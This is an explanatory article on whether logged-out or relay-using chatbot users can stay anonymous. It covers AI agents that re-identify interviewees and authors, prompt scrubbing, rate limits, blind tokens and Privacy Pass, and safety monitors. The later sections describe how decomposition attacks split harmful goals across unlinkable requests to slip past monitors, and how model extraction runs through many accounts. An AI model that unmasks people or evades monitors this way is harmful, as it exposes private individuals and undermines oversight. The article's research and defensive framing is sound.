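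In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI system had asked professionals how they use AI, with some identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work. A language model with web search linked six of the 24 to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author.

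Li notified Anthropic the day after the release. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to let the raw transcripts be published and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that they had succeeded with nine. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 convincing matches, or 3.4 percent, accepting a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs. Scientists were easier to find than other workers because a description of a research project can lead to a paper that names them.

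Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these names, so Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public profiles. The best models with web search identified the right person in about 48 percent of the interviews. Three models that anyone can download did so in 15 to 28 percent without search, using only what they learned in training. Professors were much easier to identify than actors, who share their film credits with whole casts.

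#### Ordinary ChatGPT conversations

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used text much closer to a relay user's prompts. The researchers started with 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from their own group of at most 12 users. A language model selected 30 conversations that touched on private matters, and the researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths.

Given all 30 conversations, a Gemini agent with web search correctly named one member of the group. It combined an affiliation, a rough location, a job and a research topic, then compared events in the chats with public career histories. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a broad set of people.

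One success proves that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. The researchers don't know how many people wrote the 30 conversations, and a research group has more public traces than most households. A model provider could see the same clues only if it could tell which conversations belonged together. Duck.ai gives it no identifier for that, so it would first have to group them by their text.

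#### Recognising the author from a single text

Some models can now name an author without searching. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7 in incognito mode, and it named her as the most likely author. It also identified her from a school progress report and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, according to The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*.

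Piper has published a great deal under her own name. When she gave Claude messages written by a friend who hadn't, it failed to identify the friend but guessed two of the friend's friends, one of them Piper. People pick up writing habits from one another, so a wrong guess can name someone the author knows.

In November, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested models' ability to identify authors from their writing on a much larger scale in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*. Without web access or a list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewers behind 55 percent of 15,136 confidential reviews for a machine-learning conference. It also named the accounts behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments, and 69 percent of those by people with more than 500 posts in the past year.

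The models mostly recognised people whose writing was probably in their training data. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 92 percent of the stories by writers it described as very familiar, and none of the 91 stories by writers it described as unfamiliar. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 79 percent of comments in a Reddit community for C++ programmers but only 13 percent in one about anthropology.

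Fable 5.2's confidence ratings also helped predict whether it was right. On public texts, it was right 87 percent of the time when it rated its confidence at 25 percent or higher. That is far better than the matches in the illustration above, but about one in eight of these answers still named the wrong person.

A model is unlikely to name the tenant from her writing style if she has never published anything under her name. But if she posts often on Reddit, it might match her style to her username, and her posts there could lead to her name.

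### How far prompts resemble posts and interviews

Prompts aren't unusually short for online writing. Pham and colleagues report a median of 43 words in a large collection of Reddit posts, about the same as for prompts in WildChat. But the Reddit collection has about 300 posts per user, compared with seven conversations per user in WildChat. An attacker therefore has much less text from each chatbot user, unless that person uses the chatbot heavily.

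Interviews are less like prompts. In Wen and Li's artificial interviews, each person gave eight answers totalling roughly 800 words. The AI interviewer began by asking about the person's work, and nearly half of the identifying details appeared in the first answer. Someone asking a chatbot to convert a recipe to metric units has no reason to describe their career.

A long conversation can draw out more identifying details, though. Ko and colleagues point out that a chatbot may ask follow-up questions, while a search engine only returns links. If the tenant asks about eviction, the chatbot may ask for her state, the date of the notice and what happened when the police came. Each answer makes the advice more useful but also shrinks her anonymity set.

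The researchers also disagree on what counts as success. Wen and Li counted 43 identifiable interviews in Anthropic's collection, while another team that included both of them counted 53 because it also accepted matches to a small group of people, such as a paper's co-authors. Li, Lermen, Ko and their colleagues all studied the same interviews with scientists, so their results don't confirm one another as strongly as separate experiments would.

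### What users and relays can do about it

#### Contracts

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider keeps no copy of an anonymous chat. This helps most against grouping, which needs many conversations. It helps less against matching, because the provider could compute an embedding of the chat and compare it with its identified chats before deleting the text. That might well breach the contract, but neither the user nor the relay could detect it. The contract also doesn't cover chats the user saved earlier in her own account.

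#### Scrubbing

Scrubbing means removing or rewriting identifying details before the prompt reaches the provider. Pham and colleagues tested the scrubber used by OpenAnonymity, a relay service. The scrubber uses a language model to replace names of people, companies, projects and places with labels such as "[ORG_1]", and to remove emojis, catchphrases and unusual capitals. They also tested StyleRemix, which they set to rewrite every prompt in a formal style.

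Neither defence meaningfully changed how many users the attack matched. The scrubber has to preserve what the user is asking, and that is what embeddings measure. The researchers also count a user as detected if a single conversation is matched, so a defence has to work on every conversation. OpenAnonymity's scrubber did preserve most of the prompts' content, scoring about 4.8 out of 5 on that measure.

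Pham and colleagues also designed a defence called PromptEmbad, which adds text meant to mislead the embedding model about the conversation's topic. It disrupted grouping more than the other defences but barely affected matching to accounts, and a provider that looked for the added text could find it. PromptEmbad received a perfect score for preserving content, but the researchers had told the scoring model to ignore any added text, so the score doesn't show whether a chatbot would still answer the question properly.

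Scrubbing has worked better against agents that search the web. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested several methods on the 53 interviews they had found to be identifiable. Their method, AURA, uses a model with web search to list the details that could identify each interviewee. It then masks those passages, writes possible replacements and chooses the version that reveals least.

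The table shows how many people three attacking models could still identify, and how much of the information useful to researchers survived.

| Method | Still identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a Microsoft tool that masks names and similar details | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model, with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a language model, with minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
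| An earlier method that rewrites repeatedly against a simulated attacker | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, adapted to each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

The detailed instructions protected people less than the minimal ones, possibly because they also listed what the model should preserve. The most extreme method, which replaces words at random to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy, stopped every identification at its strictest setting but also removed all of the information.

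Wen and Li found similar limits to masking names. They tested 143 artificial interviews that at least one of their 12 attackers had solved. After Presidio masked the names, 85.3 percent of the interviews were still solved by at least one attacker. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the attackers' average success from 75.1 to 34.2 percent, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

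False details may be acceptable in a research interview, but they can make a chatbot's advice wrong. If the tenant names a different state, she may get the wrong eviction law. She can safely change her partner's job or leave out her street, because the answer doesn't depend on either.

If the relay rewrites a prompt to disguise its author, the relay has access to the original, and asking a chatbot to do it would send the original to another provider. AURA works with models that people can run on their own machines, but the smaller of the two that Li and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters, too many for most laptops. Rewritten text also keeps its subject, which is why Desai and colleagues found that rewriting with AI protected authors only partly.

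#### Models that refuse to identify people

AI companies could train their models to refuse such requests, but Desai and colleagues report that current models rarely do. When Wen and Li told their agents not to identify anyone, average success fell to 21.6 percent, but in 37 percent of the cases where an agent withheld the name, its searches had already found it. An attacker can also split the work into harmless-looking steps, such as summarising a text and searching for similar profiles, or use a downloaded model without the company's safeguards. Refusals offer even less protection against a provider that compares embeddings, because comparing them doesn't require a chatbot.

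#### Hardware that hides the text

If a trusted execution environment works as intended, the company running the model cannot read the prompts, so it cannot match, group or search them. On Duck.ai, this protection covers only the Tinfoil models, and DuckDuckGo's own servers may still be able to read the prompts.

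## Limiting use without knowing who the user is

Every answer uses a chatbot company's computing time, even when the company can't identify the user or read the prompt. The tenant's question about eviction uses very little, but a program that asks one question a second asks 86,400 a day. Companies therefore set rate limits, which cap how many requests one user can make in a given time.

Rate limits also slow people who copy a model's answers in bulk, for instance to train a rival model, and people who use programs to produce spam. DuckDuckGo forbids automated querying of Duck.ai and using it to train an AI model, but forbidding this doesn't by itself prevent it. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, make abuse harder to limit because harmless agents also send requests quickly. In an example from Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), a person ordering a pizza online makes five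 requests, one every ten seconds, while an agent might make all five in one second.

### How a token bucket works

A token bucket is a common way to apply a rate limit. Its "tokens" are only a running count, called permits here to avoid confusion with blind tokens.

1. The service gives each user a bucket that can hold a fixed number of permits, say 20, and fills it.
2. Each message uses up one permit.
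3. The service adds permits at a steady rate, here one every 72 minutes, until the bucket is full again.
4. If the bucket is empty, the service refuses the message or makes it wait for the next permit.

The tenant could send 20 messages in a burst at 9:00 and would then have to wait until 10:12 to send another. A bucket that holds *B* permits and gains *r* permits an hour allows at most *B* + *r* × *t* messages in *t* hours. Over the first 24 hours that is 20 + 20, or 40 messages, twice the long-run daily rate. A service can enforce a strict daily cap by counting messages and resetting the count at midnight, although a user can then send 20 just before midnight and 20 just after.

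### Who is stopped by a limit per address

The service also has to decide whose bucket a message counts against. Suppose a chatbot allows 20 messages a day from each IP address.

At home, the tenant shares the 20 messages with her partner. If he sends 18 in the morning, she has two left for the evening.

If 200 people share one address and each has three questions, the chatbot refuses 580 of their 600 messages. If they arrive one after another, the first six people get all their answers, the seventh gets two, and the other 193 get none, though nobody has done anything unusual.

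Someone who controls 50 addresses can send 1,000 messages a day without exceeding the limit on any of them. Raising the limit to 600 per address would let all 200 people get their answers, but it would also let that person send 30,000 messages a day.

Counting use by cookie would count the 200 people separately, but a person's count restarts whenever their browser deletes the cookie, so the limit mainly restrains people who aren't trying to avoid it. Browser fingerprinting affects some users more than others. Cloudflare acknowledges that websites are more likely to block people who use a VPN, and that a browser's reading mode can alter its fingerprint enough to stop a page from loading.

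A service can also count use by device, if the hardware can prove that the device is a genuine phone, or by a credential that the service gives each person. The table compares a cap per address with a cap per credential.

| What the service counts | Two people at home | 200 people behind one address | One operator with 50 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address, 20 a day | 20 messages between them | 20 messages between them | 1,000 messages |
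| Address, 600 a day | 600 messages between them | 600 messages between them | 30,000 messages |
| Credential, 20 a day | 20 each | 20 each | 20 for each credential the operator can get |

A model provider can't use IP addresses to count each user's requests when they come through a privacy relay, because all of the relay's users appear under the relay's address. If OpenAI applied a small cap to Duck.ai's address, a few heavy users could shut out everyone else. The relay therefore has to count each user's requests, since it can still see the users' own addresses.

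Companies publish few exact usage limits. DuckDuckGo's terms forbid users to get around Duck.ai's rate limits but don't give a daily number. OpenAI describes text chats on ChatGPT's free plan as unlimited unless it suspects abuse. A company can easily tighten an unpublished limit at busy times, but a user who reaches it can't tell whether she or someone else at her IP address used up the allowance.

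### Bot checks as a price for each request

A bot check requires a little effort from the sender for each request or each visit. A CAPTCHA sets a task meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A browser challenge runs a script, usually without the visitor noticing, to check whether the visitor's software behaves like an ordinary browser.

A third kind, called proof of work, makes the visitor's device solve a small computing puzzle. The service sends a random text, and the device has to find a number that, when combined with the text, produces a hash beginning with 20 zero bits. No shortcut is known, so the device tries one number after another, about a million (2²⁰) on average. The service can check the answer by computing a single hash.

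If the tenant's laptop computes a million hashes a second, she waits about a second for her message to go through. Sending a million messages would take the same laptop about 12 days. An old phone ten times slower would take about ten seconds per message, while an operator with fast hardware would hardly notice the delay.

The service can use the puzzle without recognising anyone, but the puzzle doesn't cap how many messages a person can send. Someone who earns more from each answer than the computing costs will keep sending them. Other checks can reduce privacy. *Privacy Pass is Anamorphic* (Kutyłowski and Sobolewski, 2026) cites a 2023 study which found that Google's reCAPTCHA used tracking cookies to judge how risky a visitor was.

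Repeating a check for every message would also be tiresome. A service could instead check the tenant once and give her a supply of passes for later messages. But if it numbered the passes and recorded who got which, it could trace every message back to her.

### How a blind token works

A blind signature lets a company sign a pass without seeing its number. The cryptographer David Chaum invented the method in the 1980s. *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures* (Bhardwaj, 2025) compares it to signing a sealed envelope with the message inside.

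The example below uses RSA, an encryption and signature method, with very small numbers. All calculations are modulo 33, meaning that only the remainder after division by 33 is kept. The issuer publishes the modulus 33 and the exponent 3, and keeps the exponent 7 secret. Raising a number to one of these powers and then the other gives back the original number.

1. **Issue.** The tenant asks for a token. The issuer checks that she hasn't used up her daily allowance, and her browser picks a random serial number, 5.
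2. **Blinding.** Her browser picks a second random number, 2, and computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7. It sends the 7 to the issuer.
3. **Signing.** The issuer computes 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28, and sends back the 28.
4. **Unblinding.** Her browser divides 28 by 2 and gets 14. The finished token is the pair 5 and 14.
5. **Spending.** She sends the token to the chatbot, which computes 14³ = 2,744. This leaves 5, so the signature is valid. The chatbot also checks that nobody has spent number 5 before, and adds it to a list.

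Unblinding works because signing changes the blinding factor in a predictable way. The issuer has computed (5 × 2³)⁷ = 5⁷ × 2²¹, and 2²¹ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by the modulus. Dividing the blinded signature by 2 therefore gives 5⁷, the signature the issuer would have produced by signing 5 directly.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the chatbot sees only 5 and 14. Even if one company plays both roles, it can't match the two pairs. The 7 could be serial number 5 blinded with 2, or equally serial number 13 blinded with 4, since 13 × 4³ = 832 also leaves a remainder of 7. Every other usable serial number also has a blinding factor that turns it into 7, so more computing power wouldn't help the company find the right one.

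#### Why real keys are much larger

The modulus 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Anyone who knows these factors can work out the secret exponent, which is the number that, multiplied by the public exponent 3, leaves 1 after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. That number is 7, and anyone who has it can sign as many tokens as they like. In practice the modulus usually has at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits, and nobody is known to be able to factor a well-chosen number of that size.

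With small numbers, the supply of serial numbers would also run out. Privacy Pass, a widely used system of blind tokens, gives each token 32 random bytes, so two users are extremely unlikely to pick the same ones. Real systems also sign a scrambled version of the serial number, not the number itself. Without this step, a cheat could pick 14 as a signature, cube it to get the serial number 5, and present a token that the issuer never signed.

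### Privacy Pass

In his illustrated primer *Anonymous credentials*, the cryptographer Matthew Green describes Privacy Pass as the most widely deployed anonymous credential standard. Cloudflare, Apple, Google and Brave use it under various names, mostly to spare people CAPTCHAs. Green estimates that billions of people rely on it every day, often without knowing.

In Privacy Pass, an attester decides who may have tokens and how many, an issuer signs the tokens, and a website accepts them. In Cloudflare's example, the attester allows each user 100 tokens an hour.

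If a chatbot accepted 20 tokens a day from each person, the 200 people behind one address could each send 20 messages, and the operator with 50 addresses could also send only 20. But the limit depends on the attester's check. If the attester gives tokens to anyone with an account, an operator with 50 accounts can again send 1,000 messages. The attester therefore has to ask for something that is hard to obtain in large numbers, such as a phone or a payment card.

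The tenant may therefore have to identify herself to get tokens. The attester learns that she collected 20 of them, but the signatures don't reveal which questions she used them for. The same method could let someone prove they are an adult without giving a name.

#### What Privacy Pass cannot do

Nobody can revoke an individual token once the issuer has signed it, so an unspent token stays valid for as long as the issuer's key does. If the chatbot's operator detects an attack, it can refuse that request, but the attacker can keep spending their remaining tokens. The operator also can't tell whether the person spending a token is the one who received it, so people can sell their tokens.

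A user also can't safely spend the same token at two websites, because the sites could compare serial numbers and see that it came from the same person. She needs separate tokens for each message and each site. With RSA, each token adds about half a kilobyte of data, or about 500 kilobytes for 1,000 messages.

#### What can still link the tenant

Blind signatures hide which token belongs to whom, but they don't hide the tenant's IP address. If she collects tokens under her own name and spends one ten minutes later from the same address, the company can guess that both requests came from her home, so she still needs a relay or another way to hide her address.

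Timing can also link the two steps. In one version of Privacy Pass, the website sends the user a random challenge and her browser requests a token for that challenge, so it collects and spends the token within moments. A company that both issues and accepts tokens could match them by comparing the times. Green thinks this would probably be difficult at Cloudflare, which handles hundreds of thousands of transactions a second, although a quick analysis of the risk gave mixed results. It would be far easier at a small chatbot service that issued ten tokens an hour. Collecting tokens in advance and spending them later reduces the risk.

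### Credentials that last for more than one request

Newer proposals try to avoid issuing a separate token for every message. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a user could prove that her balance is at least 50 credits without disclosing the balance.

#### A fixed number of uses

*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a credential, called ARC, that a person can use a fixed number of times without the service being able to link one use to another. If someone exceeds the limit, their request contains a value the service has already seen, and the service refuses it.

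In Cloudflare's tests, a server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue one ARC credential for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 single-use tokens of the fastest kind. Checking each use takes longer with ARC, at 0.74 milliseconds per proof compared with about 0.06 milliseconds per token, but both times are short compared with the several seconds a chatbot may take to answer. Unlike a simple blind token, one ARC credential also works safely at several websites.

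Anyone who stores ARC requests could use a future quantum computer to link those made with the same credential. Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, explains that each use produces a value based on the user's secret number plus a small counter. Today's computers can't recover that sum from the value, but a large quantum computer could. If it recovered 1,000,003 from one request and 1,000,007 from another, the two almost certainly came from the same credential, because real secrets are so large that two people's would hardly ever be that close.

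Blind RSA tokens don't have this weakness. A quantum computer could factor the modulus and forge new tokens, but it couldn't link old ones, for the same reason that nobody can tell whether the 7 in the example came from 5 or 13. Patton says such computers could arrive as early as 2029 and argues that any new system should at least keep past users unlinkable. Patton also described a possible fix for ARC, but it would need computation proportional to the number of uses allowed.

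In July 2026 the Privacy Pass group at the IETF, which sets internet standards, stopped work on ARC. According to the status record of a companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group stopped because it hadn't managed to develop an attractive version that would stay unlinkable against quantum computers.

#### A balance with hidden change

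A fixed number of uses is a crude measure for a chatbot, since analysing a long contract costs far more than answering a short question. Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, propose credits that people can spend in different amounts. In their example, a user with 1,000 credits makes a request that costs 50:

1. Her device proves that she has at least 50 credits, without revealing the total.
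2. It also reveals her token's serial number, which the service adds to its list of spent tokens.
3. The service issues a new token worth the remaining 950 credits. It can't see this balance or the new token's serial number.

She uses the new token for her next request, and the service can't tell that the two requests came from the same person. The service has to store 32 bytes for each spent token, so a chatbot that answered a billion messages a day would add 32 gigabytes daily unless the tokens expired.

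These credits give the service more control than Privacy Pass does. Schlesinger points out in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* that a user can make only one request at a time with a token, because she has to wait for the service to return her unspent credits. The service can also cut someone off by refusing to return them. Cloudflare suggests deducting more credits for suspicious requests, so that an attacker runs out sooner than an ordinary user. If the service wrongly suspected the tenant, she would lose her remaining credits and find it hard to appeal without revealing who she was.

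Schlesinger and Katz warn that the service can still link a user's payments by IP address and request timing, and that it sees the amount of each payment. If the tenant uploads a long lease and asks five questions about it, five similar and unusually large payments in a row would suggest one person. Rounding prices up to a few fixed amounts would make such payments harder to link.

Each token also contains a context value that the service can read and that carries over to the token returned as change. The service could secretly give every user a different value and follow each one from payment to payment. Schlesinger and Katz therefore require a service to give everyone in the same group the same value if it promises full unlinkability. The tenant couldn't check this from her own token alone and would have to compare it with other people's.

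Mao, Liao and colleagues (2024) proposed partially blind signatures for language models, which raise a similar issue. The issuer can read one agreed part of the token, such as its expiry date, but not the rest. The expiry date reveals little if thousands of users share it, but one exact to the second might belong to a single person.

#### A deposit instead of a name

In *ZK API Usage Credits*, a proposal from an Ethereum blockchain research forum, users don't need to identify themselves to an issuer. In one example, a user deposits 100 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and makes 500 anonymous requests to a language model. Anyone who spends the same credit twice reveals their secret key and loses the deposit.

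A straight line illustrates how such a penalty can work. The line's height at position 0 is the user's secret, and each request reveals one point on the line. Many lines pass through any single point, so one request doesn't give away the secret, but a second point on the same line does. If someone spends a credit twice and reveals a height of 17 at position 2 and 29 at position 5, the line rises by 4 per step. It therefore started at 9, which is the secret. Honest users spend each credit once and use a new line for each, so they never reveal two points on the same line.

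The deposit deters overspending without anyone checking an identity document, but it excludes people who don't have the money or can't easily buy digital currency. The deposit may also leave a public trail to the account that paid it, even though the requests don't.

### The Open Anonymity Project

Pham and colleagues, who tested the Open Anonymity Project's tool for removing personal details from prompts, cite the post in which Ken Ziyu Liu and Erik Chi set out the project's approach, *Unlinkable inference as a user privacy architecture* (February 2026). "Inference" means running a model to get an answer. The project combines blind tokens with temporary passwords, and Open Anonymity describes the process in the notes to its software:

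1. The user gets tickets, which are blind tokens, from an issuer. In the project's sample software, she has to present an access credential first, so the issuer may know who she is.
2. She gives tickets to a server called a station, which checks their signatures without learning who received them.
3. The station obtains a temporary API key and passes it to her. The sample software gets these keys from OpenRouter, a company that gives customers access to many providers' models.
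4. Her device uses the key to send the prompt directly to the AI service.

The prompt never passes through the station. This is the main difference from an ordinary Duck.ai text chat, where DuckDuckGo decrypts the prompt before sending it on. Liu argued in *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, an episode of the podcast The Brave Technologist, that an intermediary that reads everyone's prompts becomes another place where users' information accumulates.

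The AI service may still see the user's IP address unless she hides it in some other way. Messages sent with the same key can also be linked to each other, which is a reason to replace the key often. If she obtains a ticket, exchanges it and sends her prompt within seconds, the timing may connect her to the ticket issuer's records.

Liu also acknowledged on the podcast that the design offers little protection when the prompt identifies its author, as an uploaded CV does. As a remedy, Liu suggested a "secretary", a model that runs on the user's device or in protected hardware. It would know the user's private affairs, answer most questions itself and send only the necessary details of harder ones to a stronger model.

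The table compares these methods. Each assumes that the user's own software follows the rules.

| Method | What it can enforce | Who may know the user at issue | What can still link her requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass | One request per token | The attester | IP address, timing |
| ARC | A fixed number of uses | Whoever approves the credential | IP address, timing, a future quantum computer |
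| Anonymous Credit Tokens | A budget, one request at a time, early withdrawal | Whoever grants or sells the credits | IP address, timing, amounts, a personal context value |
| Deposit | A prepaid budget, with a penalty for double spending | Possibly nobody, though the payment may be traceable | IP address, timing |
| Open Anonymity | A limited supply of tickets for temporary keys | The ticket issuer | IP address, timing, use of the same key |

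None of these methods gives a company everything an account does. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft on letting automated programs identify themselves anonymously, lists rate limits as possible but rules out lists of approved or banned users, because such lists depend on recognising someone across requests. A company can refuse to return a user's change, but it can't recognise her if she comes back with a new credential.

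### How a token can hide a tracing channel

The privacy of a blind token depends on random numbers that the user's device picks, such as the serial number and the blinding factor. Kutyłowski and Sobolewski describe how a dishonest app could instead encrypt the user's identity, make the result look like a random number and use it in the token. The token would work normally, but anyone with the right decryption key could find out whose it was.

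They proved that this is possible with both standard kinds of Privacy Pass token and with ARC. An auditor couldn't detect it by studying the messages, even with every secret key that the issuer officially uses, because the altered numbers look just like random ones to anyone without the hidden key.

The risk comes from software or hardware that the user can't inspect. Kutyłowski and Sobolewski give as examples an app whose code is deliberately hard to read, a government-issued smart card, a security chip inside a phone, and an operating system that tampers with an honest app. The finding doesn't mean that anyone has traced Privacy Pass users this way. It also doesn't break the blind signature itself, and with honest software the issuer still can't match 7 to 5.

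Measures to stop people from selling tokens could make this risk more common. A service can have a device's security chip create the tokens, so that nobody can copy them to another device. But such chips are designed to keep outsiders, including the user, from reading or changing what happens inside. She would have to trust the chip's maker, much as she trusts DuckDuckGo to discard her IP address.

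For the publicly verifiable kind of Privacy Pass token, Kutyłowski and Sobolewski propose a separate "watchdog" app that mixes fresh randomness into the device's messages before they are sent. This destroys the message hidden in them but keeps the token valid. An issuer could block the watchdog by requiring the device to sign its messages, or to encrypt them so that the watchdog can't alter them. Some of the hidden channels Kutyłowski and Sobolewski designed also survive any change that leaves the token valid.

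They also see a legitimate use for the method: several organisations could each hold part of the decryption key, so that they could identify a serious offender only if enough of them agreed. Existing servers and apps could support this without a new kind of token, so a user couldn't tell from her tokens whether such a scheme was in place or who held the key.

A milder version has been proposed as an extension to Privacy Pass, in which the issuer puts a mark in a token that only the issuer can read. One bit is enough to flag a user as risky, but each further bit could halve the user's anonymity set again.

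## Refusing, slowing and blocking users who have no account

A rate limit caps how much someone can ask, whatever the questions are about. Chatbot companies also have to deal with people who ask for something harmful, and can stop many of these people without identifying them.

### Safeguards that judge only the text

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, write that AI agents typically have two layers of defence. The first is safety training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. The second is a classifier, a separate program that reads the traffic and can block it. Pramod and colleagues call the first layer brittle, because people have found many ways to get harmful content out of trained models.

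Both layers check the text, so they work the same way for logged-out visitors and account holders. A relay can add more checks. OpenAI gives developers a free moderation tool that scores text for harmful content. It also suggests limiting the length of prompts and answers to reduce misuse.

Wrongly refusing one request does little harm. The tenant's question mentions her partner and the police, so a crude classifier might stop it, but she can rephrase it and ask again immediately.

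A company can also offer less to people it doesn't know. In 2024 OpenAI blocked more kinds of content for logged-out visitors, and it still keeps its strongest models from them. Life-science organisations whose work needs a less restricted service can apply for OpenAI's special access programme, so OpenAI doesn't have to guess whether an unknown person asking about a dangerous microbe is a researcher. But a researcher who wants to stay anonymous gets the restricted version.

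### Misuse that appears only across conversations

These safeguards can miss misuse that no single conversation reveals. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used AI models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as many honest applicants do, so a company could recognise the fraud only by looking at many such requests together.

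#### Remembering one user's prompts

Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's prompts. It keeps those a classifier rated most harmful, because a list of the latest 30 would soon fill up with harmless questions. A language model then reads the list and judges the user as a whole.

They measured success by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The list raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of two models as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller one.

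The monitor still wrongly flagged many cases when harmful prompts were rare. In tests where they made up a tenth or less of a harmful user's prompts, only 13 to 19 percent of flags were correct at a threshold that caught 90 percent of the harmful cases.

This design needs a stable account or identifier. For a logged-out user, the company would have to link the list to a cookie or an IP address. If it used a session identifier, the list would start empty at every visit.

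#### Comparing requests from all users

A company can also look for related requests without working out who sent them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each new request for suspicion.
2. The system computes an embedding of the request and places it in a cluster with similar requests from other users.
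3. If the request scores high enough, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together.
4. The model decides whether to allow the new request.

The researchers tested the monitor on simulated traffic. AI agents split hacking exercises into separate conversations, which the researchers mixed with harmless coding and web conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81 to 87 percent of the campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4 to 3.1 percent of the harmless conversations. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 75 percent of the campaigns, with a false positive rate of 2.7 percent.

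With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the figures were 66 and 55 percent, at a false positive rate of about 1.5 percent. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. A popular chatbot probably has a far higher ratio of harmless to harmful conversations, so these results may overstate what its monitor would catch.

About 99 percent of requests took hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor, because the system rarely calls the language model. The monitor also caught people who kept trying to trick the model into answering, because they reused variants of the same prompt under different user names.

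On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, even a 2.4 percent error rate means a wrongful refusal in 24,000 of them. That may be tolerable if each person affected loses one answer, but it would be hard to defend if each lost an account.

#### Detection without any identifier

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for services that cannot rely on accounts, sessions or IP addresses to identify users. It uses two programs that compute embeddings. The first checks whether a new request means almost the same as an earlier one. If so, the system gives the new request the same verdict. Otherwise, it uses the second program, which the researchers trained to place requests for parts of the same harmful goal close together, even when their subjects differ. The system blocks the new request if it lands close enough to an earlier one.

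The researchers assembled 3.62 million requests, including parts of more than 8,600 harmful goals, and set aside a tenth for testing. The system blocked at least one part of more than 76 percent of the harmful goals and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2 percent of harmless requests. In one test, the first block came on average between the second and third parts, so the model had usually answered at least one part by then.

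Four months later, Bowen Sun, the lead author, and a partly different team published a more pessimistic result in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that if a service can't link identities and people can retry after a refusal, monitoring can't stop misuse split across requests without also affecting ordinary users who ask for the same things. An innocent person may send the same question as someone with a harmful plan, and the service can't tell them apart from the text. The researchers say that a service needs something more, such as a reliable way to link identities or a cost for each new one.

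#### Copying a model through many accounts

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied people who use many accounts to copy a model's answers in bulk. Khilar treated each hashed IP address in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as an account, and added 50 cooperating accounts, each no busier than a typical user's.

Khilar's three detectors caught undisguised campaigns 86 to 100 percent of the time on 17 weeks of data not used to design them, with a false alarm rate of about 2 percent. In an earlier test, monitors that looked at one account at a time caught almost no campaigns.

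However, the added accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts in each test, far more than a real provider would face. Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use when added accounts made up 2.5 percent or less.

Ordinary users can also look coordinated. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problems before a homework deadline. A company testing a model from several accounts set off one detector in about 80 percent of weeks.

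Some operators forward real customers' questions through many accounts, and Khilar argues that a monitor that reads only questions may be unable to detect these operators. Duck.ai also forwards real people's questions, but openly and under contracts with the providers. A provider couldn't distinguish the two kinds of relay by the text of the questions alone.

#### What this monitoring costs in privacy

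To compare conversations, a company must keep something from each one. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) warns that a company would have to store and search sensitive histories, which raises questions about consent, access and how long to keep them. A monitor may be able to store embeddings instead of text, but researchers have used embeddings to match anonymous prompts to known users.

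This conflicts with zero data retention. If a provider deletes the tenant's question as soon as it has answered, it can't compare the question with one that arrives an hour later. Such a provider therefore depends mainly on safeguards that check one conversation at a time.

### OpenAI's safety identifier

When requests come through a relay, OpenAI can't easily tell which ones belong to the same user unless the relay attaches a safety identifier to each. This identifier is usually a hash of the user's username or email address, or a session identifier if the user isn't logged in. It replaces an older field with the same purpose, according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. OpenAI recommends the safety identifier but doesn't require it.

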